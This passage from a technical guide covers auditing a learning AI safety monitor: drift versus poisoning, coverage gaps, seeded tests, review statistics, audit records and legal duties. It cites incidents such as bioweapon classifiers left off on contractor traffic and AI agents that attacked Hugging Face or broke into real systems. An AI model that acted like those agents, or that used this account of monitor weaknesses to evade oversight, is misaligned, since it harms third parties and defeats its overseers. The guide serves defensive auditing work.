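Staff should first stop all learning, including changes to thresholds and user baselines, while the monitor keeps blocking and flagging as before. They should save the current version and set new messages aside. As with Cisco's rule, an attacker could trigger the pause on purpose, so it needs a deadline, such as two working days. If staff have not finished by then, learning can resume without the disputed messages.

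Staff should then compare the present with the frozen reference in two ways. To check whether the traffic has changed, they can run the launch version of the monitor on both old and recent traffic, so that the version stays constant. To check whether the monitor has changed, they can run the launch and current versions on the vetted examples. If the current version judges those examples less accurately but the traffic looks the same, the likely causes are a faulty update or slow poisoning, and staff should return to an earlier version immediately. If only the traffic has changed, they have more time to investigate.

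They should then find out which accounts are behind the change. Suppose 30 of the latest 100 messages score above 0.2, compared with 5 of 100 in the reference, and 22 of those 30 come from two accounts that sent no other messages. Without these accounts, 8 of the remaining 78 messages score above 0.2, and the difference from the reference shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.05. A change spread over hundreds of accounts is more likely to come from honest users, although an attacker with many accounts can produce the same pattern.

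People have to read some of the new messages to find out whether they are harmful, because numbers alone cannot show this. The sample should include messages that the monitor passed, and reviewers should not see its verdicts. If they read 100 random messages of the new kind and find none harmful, the true share of harmful messages could still be as high as 2.95% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the threshold. At five minutes per message, the review takes just over eight hours. This is enough to choose a response, but properly estimating all the harm the monitor misses requires a larger audit.

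| What staff find | What to do with the messages | What to do with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, from many accounts | Add a reviewed sample to the baseline | Recalculate the threshold and put the new version through the approval checks |
| Harmless, mostly from a few accounts | Apply the cap on examples per account | Resume learning |
| Harmful, and the monitor flags them | Keep them out of the baseline and store them as labelled attacks | Resume learning from other traffic |
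| Harmful, and only the launch version flags them | Keep them out of the baseline and store them as labelled attacks | Roll back to the last version that flags them |
| Harmful, and every version misses them | Keep them out of the baseline and store them as labelled attacks | Add a temporary filter and retrain |
| Unclear | Keep them set aside | Label more before learning from them |

After any adaptation, staff should continue to compare against the original reference, even if they also create a newer one, for the same reason they compare each new version of the monitor with the first.

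### Why a statistical test cannot prove intent

A test sees only the data. If an honest customer and an attacker send identical messages, any test gives identical results for both.

*Online AutoML* (2026) warns against treating drift as conclusive proof of poisoning. In its poisoning experiments on network data from connected devices, a standard drift detector sometimes raised an alarm when poisoning occurred, but these cases were few compared with all the drift it reported.

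In a new service, the speed of a change is a poor guide to its cause, despite the common rule of thumb that sudden changes suggest an attack and gradual ones suggest ordinary drift. An advertising campaign can change a chatbot's traffic overnight, and a patient attacker can poison a monitor over months. A lack of change doesn't rule out an attack either. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that fraudsters who imitate normal transactions can leave the overall pattern of data unchanged.

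Even a useful clue can leave an attack less likely than not. Suppose attacks cause 5% of alarms, and the change that triggers the alarm is concentrated in a few accounts in 80% of those cases but in only 10% of other alarms. Finding this pattern raises the probability of an attack from 5% to about 30%, which is enough to justify reading the messages but not banning the customers.

Staff can usually protect the monitor without knowing whether someone distorted its baseline on purpose. A customer's faulty script that sends 5,000 copies of one message can distort a baseline as badly as an attacker can, and the same cap and rollback deal with both. Intent matters more when the operator is deciding whether to close an account or call the police. Staff then need other evidence, such as several accounts that share a payment card, or a user who repeatedly rewords a blocked request until it gets through.

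## Auditing the monitor in its first weeks

Auditors should start by measuring coverage, the share of messages that the monitor scores. A new monitor can pass every accuracy test before launch and still fail to protect people if some of the traffic never reaches it. Estimating how many harmful messages it misses is worthwhile only after coverage has been checked.

### Eleven months without a biology classifier

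Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, disclosed a large coverage failure. In May 2025, the company first released models protected by classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have kept out someone seeking a bioweapon.

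The cause was one setting, intended only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging. The logs would therefore have contained no biology alerts from contractors, whether or not any contractor had misbehaved.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the 62 and found none that gave an attacker usable help, according to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026). The gap probably did little damage, but Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of the biological risk from "very low" to "low" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

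This case is relevant to a cold start because the gap opened the day the safeguards launched, and a simple test that day could have found it. It is not evidence about poisoning, because these classifiers did not learn from live traffic. Anthropic had promised in its 2025 safeguards report to keep checking whether its protections were sufficient, but its February 2026 risk assessment left out the contractor platforms, so nobody was checking there.

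The August report also described a filter meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data for new models. Staff had misconfigured it, so it let them through for several model generations before anyone noticed. A learning monitor depends on a similar filter to keep flagged messages out of its training data. If that filter stops working unnoticed, the limits on poisoning that Kloft and Laskov calculated no longer hold.

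### How to measure coverage

The operator needs two counts from separate systems. In the chatbot example, the program that receives customers' messages can number each one before passing it on. The monitor then stores that number with its score. A third program compares the two lists every hour to find any message without a score.

The commentary on Anthropic's report recommends a similar design, in which an independent service records each task and the configuration in use before letting the task proceed. It also recommends that the switch for blocking not affect logging, since staff sometimes have good reasons to turn off blocking, for example in a test, but rarely to turn off logging.

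Staff should calculate coverage separately for every route into the system. Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 19,000 messages a day through its website and 1,000 through a partner's app, and none of the app traffic reaches the monitor. Overall coverage is 95%, which might look like ordinary data loss, but coverage is 100% for the website and 0% for the app.

A missing score must count as a gap, not as a harmless message. Even careful organisations make similar mistakes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

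Low coverage limits how much harm a monitor can catch. METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring covered only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal AI agents running on GPT-5.5 or models at least as powerful, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). At those levels, a monitor that catches 95% of the harmful events in the traffic it covers would catch between 71% and 89% of all harmful events, if harm were spread evenly. It might catch far fewer if attackers knew which traffic it skipped.

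Some exemptions are deliberate, such as those for test accounts. The operator should list each one with a named owner and an end date, and check that only the intended users can use it. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

Counts show that the monitor produced a score, but not that a high score leads to any action. To check that, staff need to run seeded tests, inserting examples known to be harmful or harmless into live traffic. A harmful seed passes the test only if the monitor flags it, the system takes the planned action and the record reaches the people who review alerts. The tester should use an ordinary customer account, because a seed sent from an internal account may take a different path. In Anthropic's case, one seed sent from a contractor's account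 could have revealed the gap on the first day.

### Why random review finds so few misses

Once coverage is complete, the auditor can look for harmful messages that the monitor scores but lets through. Reading a random sample of passed messages, the remedy for one-sided feedback, works well only when misses are common.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the messages the monitor passes is harmful. A random sample of 10,000 passed messages contains 0.1 harmful messages on average, so staff have about a 10% chance of finding one. At five minutes per message, reading the sample takes 833 hours. To have a 95% chance of finding one, they would need to read about 300,000 messages, which would take 25,000 hours.

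This rate is realistic. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts in the contractor traffic, or roughly one in every 111,000 exchanges. Of those, 62 did not come from Anthropic's teams or planned testing, which is about one in two million exchanges.

If staff check 10,000 random messages that the monitor passed and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 passed messages are harmful. But if the monitor passes 20,000 messages a day, up to about six a day could still be harmful, which is far too many if the harm is serious.

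Random review is most useful for finding problems that no one thought to look for. Reading a few hundred messages is enough to reveal that customers have started pasting in whole documents, or that the monitor passes everything written in Portuguese.

### What 300 seeded tests can prove

Seeded tests avoid the problem of rare events because staff decide how many harmful messages to send. The calculation that gave a limit on false positives for a threshold based on 100 scores also works for misses. If the monitor catches all *n* independent seeds, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

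p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 seeds, *p* is 0.99%. The table shows how the limit changes with the number of seeds and the number of misses.

| Seeds sent | Misses | Miss rate at most (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to harms like those that staff seeded. Staff cannot learn from 300 phishing requests how well the monitor catches requests for help with money laundering. If they divide the 300 seeds equally among six kinds of harm and the monitor catches them all, the limit for each kind is 5.8%, because each kind had only 50 tests. The seeds must also be independent, because 300 rewordings of one request may amount to little more than a single test.

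Most monitors will miss some difficult seeds. A monitor that misses one in five, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitors did on hard cybersecurity cases, would miss about 60 of 300 similar seeds, give or take 7. The test can still measure change. If the monitor misses 60 in the first week and 90 from an equally difficult set of 300 in the fourth, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and something has probably gone wrong with the monitor's learning.

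Testing only the first stage of a multi-stage monitor can be very misleading. Mowshowitz described how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI agents. The first stage flags suspicious actions, the second filters out likely false positives, and people then read about 50 cases a week. The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also removed most of the true positives. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful events and the second keeps 40% of those, people see only 36%. Staff should therefore count a seed as caught only when it reaches the human reviewers.

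### Keeping seeds from distorting the monitor

Like the frozen tests, seeds are useful only if the monitor never learns from them. The system should therefore store each seed's number in a separate list and remove those messages before any learning. Staff also need to remove them from user baselines, thresholds and the statistics that detect drift.

The monitor must not see the list of seeded messages. The people who review flagged messages should not see it either, because hidden seeds also measure how often reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer correctly labels only 45 of 50 seeded attacks, the count of confirmed attacks in ordinary traffic is probably too low.

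Seeds get less useful over time even if they never enter the training data, because staff adjust the monitor after every failure. An operator can replace a third of the seeds each month and, for the final audit, keep a separate set that the team tuning the monitor never sees. The system should also discard the chatbot's answer to any harmful seed that gets through, so that the test does not produce the material the monitor is meant to block.

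Harmless seeds need the same care. A bank could send the monitor 300 genuine questions about reporting fraud, which resemble attacks. If the monitor blocks many of them, it is also blocking customers who ask similar questions.

A learning monitor also needs a test of the filter that screens its training data. Staff can submit a harmless dummy example marked "flagged" and check that the filter rejects it. A daily test like this could have found the misconfigured filter at Anthropic long before it affected several generations of models.

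### Combining three kinds of review

Seeded tests measure how well the monitor catches known harms, and random review finds unexpected harms that are common. Targeted review covers messages that are more likely than average to be harmful ones the monitor missed, such as those scoring just below the threshold, those from accounts with earlier flags, and those on which two classifiers disagree. Because staff read a larger share of some groups of messages than others, each group's results need a different weight when they are combined.

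Suppose the chatbot passed 100,000 messages, and staff single out 1,000 as suspicious. They read 500 of those and find 4 harmful ones, so they estimate 8 in the whole group. They also read 500 of the other 99,000 and find none, so their best estimate of the total is still 8 misses. But finding none in 500 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, so the larger group could contain almost 600. An honest audit report gives both numbers, because reporting only the 8 would suggest far more certainty than staff have.

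An AI model can read everything, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with the contractor traffic, and pick out a manageable number of cases for people to review. This is the most practical way to look for rare misses, but the model can miss things too. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an outside investigation of an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The model repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

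Anthropic also worked from incomplete data when it searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-led search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The larger search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

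Finding the four known incidents again is a good check, but four is a small sample. A search that finds only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be the easiest to find, since an earlier search found three of them. Staff can run a stronger test by hiding artificial incidents, called seeds, among the transcripts. If they hide 100 seeds and the reader model finds 97, they have a much better idea of what it misses.

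### What an auditor must be able to reconstruct

An auditor should be able to find out why the monitor made any past decision. This requires a record of the message or the numbers calculated from it, the time and route, the score, the threshold, the action taken and the exact version of the monitor. For that version, the auditor also needs the list of training examples, the source of each one, the test results and the name of whoever approved the release.

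An auditor can test the record by picking 20 decisions at random, loading the stored versions and scoring the messages again. If a score does not match, some part of the record is wrong or missing. Even if all 20 match, up to 14% of decisions could still have problems, so an auditor with automated tools should try several hundred.

Monitors that update after every event are harder to reconstruct, because a busy one may go through thousands of versions a day. The operator can save a full copy every night and keep an ordered log of each later update. The auditor then loads the copy and replays the updates up to the decision being audited. If training involves randomness, the log must also contain the random seeds, or the replay will produce a slightly different model.

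These records take up little space. At 20,000 messages a day, twelve weeks produce 1.68 million records, or less than 2 gigabytes at one kilobyte each. Copies of a large neural classifier take up much more space, but a company that retrains weekly has only twelve of them by then.

An audit of the monitor's first weeks depends on how long the operator keeps its message log. With 200 messages a day and a window of 10,000 messages, the chatbot's monitor holds about 50 days of traffic. By the end of week 12, the oldest message in the window dates from week 5. Any poisoned examples from the first month have left the window by then, although the errors they caused may remain in later data, and only the log can show what happened. A company that deletes traffic after 30 days must finish its fourth-week review within that time if the review is to include the first day's messages.

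The people who run the monitor should be able to add to the log but not change or delete anything in it. This also protects them, because it lets them prove after an incident that they did not alter the evidence.

### A timetable for the first twelve weeks

The timetable below assumes that the monitor starts with a trial period in which its learned part has limited powers. The dates and limits are judgments, and operators should adapt them to their service. If traffic is low, staff should postpone a check until they have enough data for it and extend the trial accordingly.

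| When | What to check | Who checks it | Evidence to keep | Result that stops learning or extends the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0, before launch | Seeds through every route; a dummy example at the entrance to the training data | An engineer who did not build the monitor | List of routes and exemptions, test results, copy of the launch version and threshold | The system fails to act on a clear-cut seed or to log it: keep that route closed. The filter accepts the dummy: do not start learning |
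| Day 1 | Messages answered against messages scored, by route; the first flags | The engineer on duty and a reviewer | Both counts, from separate systems | Any unexplained gap: stop learning until staff have closed it |
| Week 1 | Coverage again; 100 seeds; the share of new training examples from each account | Safety staff | Seed results, labels for flagged messages, sources of training examples | An account exceeds its cap, or flagged messages have entered the training data: stop learning and return to the last clean version |
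| Week 4 | 300 new seeds; random and targeted review; the launch and current versions on the same frozen tests | Reviewers who do not tune the monitor | Every message read, its label and the reason for choosing it | Misses or false positives exceed the limit: extend the trial by four weeks. The current version does worse than the launch version: stop learning |
| Week 12 | The week 4 checks with seeds the team has never seen; reconstruction of past decisions; every exemption | An auditor from outside the team, preferably from outside the company | The auditor's report, with a list of anything the auditor could not see | Staff cannot reconstruct a decision: extend the trial. The monitor fails the same check as in week 4: replace the learned part with a frozen version |

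As after a drift alarm, the monitor keeps blocking and flagging while it is not learning.

The operator should set the limits before launch, when no one yet has a reason to defend a disappointing result. For the bank's chatbot, staff might accept a miss rate of 5% on ordinary phishing seeds and 25% on difficult ones. They should set separate limits for each kind of harm, because good results on common requests can hide a failure on a rare and dangerous one.

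With this many checks, a sound monitor may fail one by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent statistical checks, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. Staff should therefore repeat a narrowly failed seed test with fresh seeds before extending the trial, but they should not keep repeating it until it passes. A coverage gap never needs a second test, because it is a direct observation that the monitor did not score a message.

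A small company may have no independent reviewers. At the bank, someone from the fraud department could do the week 4 review, because that person knows what real phishing looks like and has no stake in the monitor's success. An outside specialist might need a few days for the week 12 audit, or much longer if the records are disorganized.

### What outside reviewers can find

An outside auditor can see only what the company provides, and recent reviews of Anthropic show how much this limit matters. The reviews mostly covered the behaviour of AI models inside the company, so they are much better evidence about access and record keeping than about monitors that learn.

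In October 2026, METR published a review of the August risk report's case that harm from misaligned models was unlikely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on the internal version of the report, which Anthropic redacted for the public. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the company removed one safety failure from the public version completely, so reviewers with internal access may be the only outsiders who can judge such evidence.

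The reviewers worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. Reading a company's own account can reveal weak arguments and counting mistakes, but it is a poor way to find a classifier that isn't running, because the company may not know about the failure either. An outsider can find more by testing the monitoring directly. According to Mowshowitz, a METR staff member who tested Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about.

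Evaluators with deeper access may be unable to publish much of their evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, which Jurkovic and colleagues had not had. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

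Every audit contract should include that right to describe what is missing. Without it, readers can't tell a complete report from one missing its most important parts. The contract should also let auditors choose which records to examine. METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the hacking incidents covers transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred and allows employees to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two can extend it.

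An auditor of a learning monitor also needs permission to send seeded test cases without warning the team that runs it. Unannounced tests check the live system rather than the company's description of it. One employee who knows the timing can arrange them safely.

Even preparing for an outside audit can be useful. While assembling files for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed.

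### Legal duties

Few laws deal directly with systems that learn after launch. Two of the clearest sets of rules are in the European Union's AI Act and US medical device regulations. Most chatbot monitors fall outside both, but the rules are useful models for an audit.

Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops. A monitor that retrains on its own verdicts is a clear example. Article 15(5) also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison training data.

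Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Other articles require automatic logging and generally require the logs to be kept for at least six months, which is long enough for all the audits in the timetable.

"High-risk" here covers only AI in certain regulated products and a list of uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. A bank's chatbot that answers questions about lost cards would not normally qualify, and neither would its monitor. A monitor built into a high-risk hiring system would probably be subject to the duties as part of that system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, but those rules contain no specific test for a learning monitor.

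The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. An operator should check the current consolidated text to see whether either article applies yet.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to AI-based medical software in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the product, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI software in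 December 2024. The guidance allows for both automatic and manual updates, but recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a change that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment.

The chatbot's operator could write such a plan voluntarily. For example, the plan could let the threshold move between 0.75 and 0.85, and allow weekly retraining on confirmed phishing examples, as long as the new version passes the frozen tests. Any other change, such as learning from a new data source or covering a new kind of harm, would need fresh approval and would restart the timetable for that part of the monitor. An auditor could then compare every update in the log with the plan and find any that nobody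 had approved.
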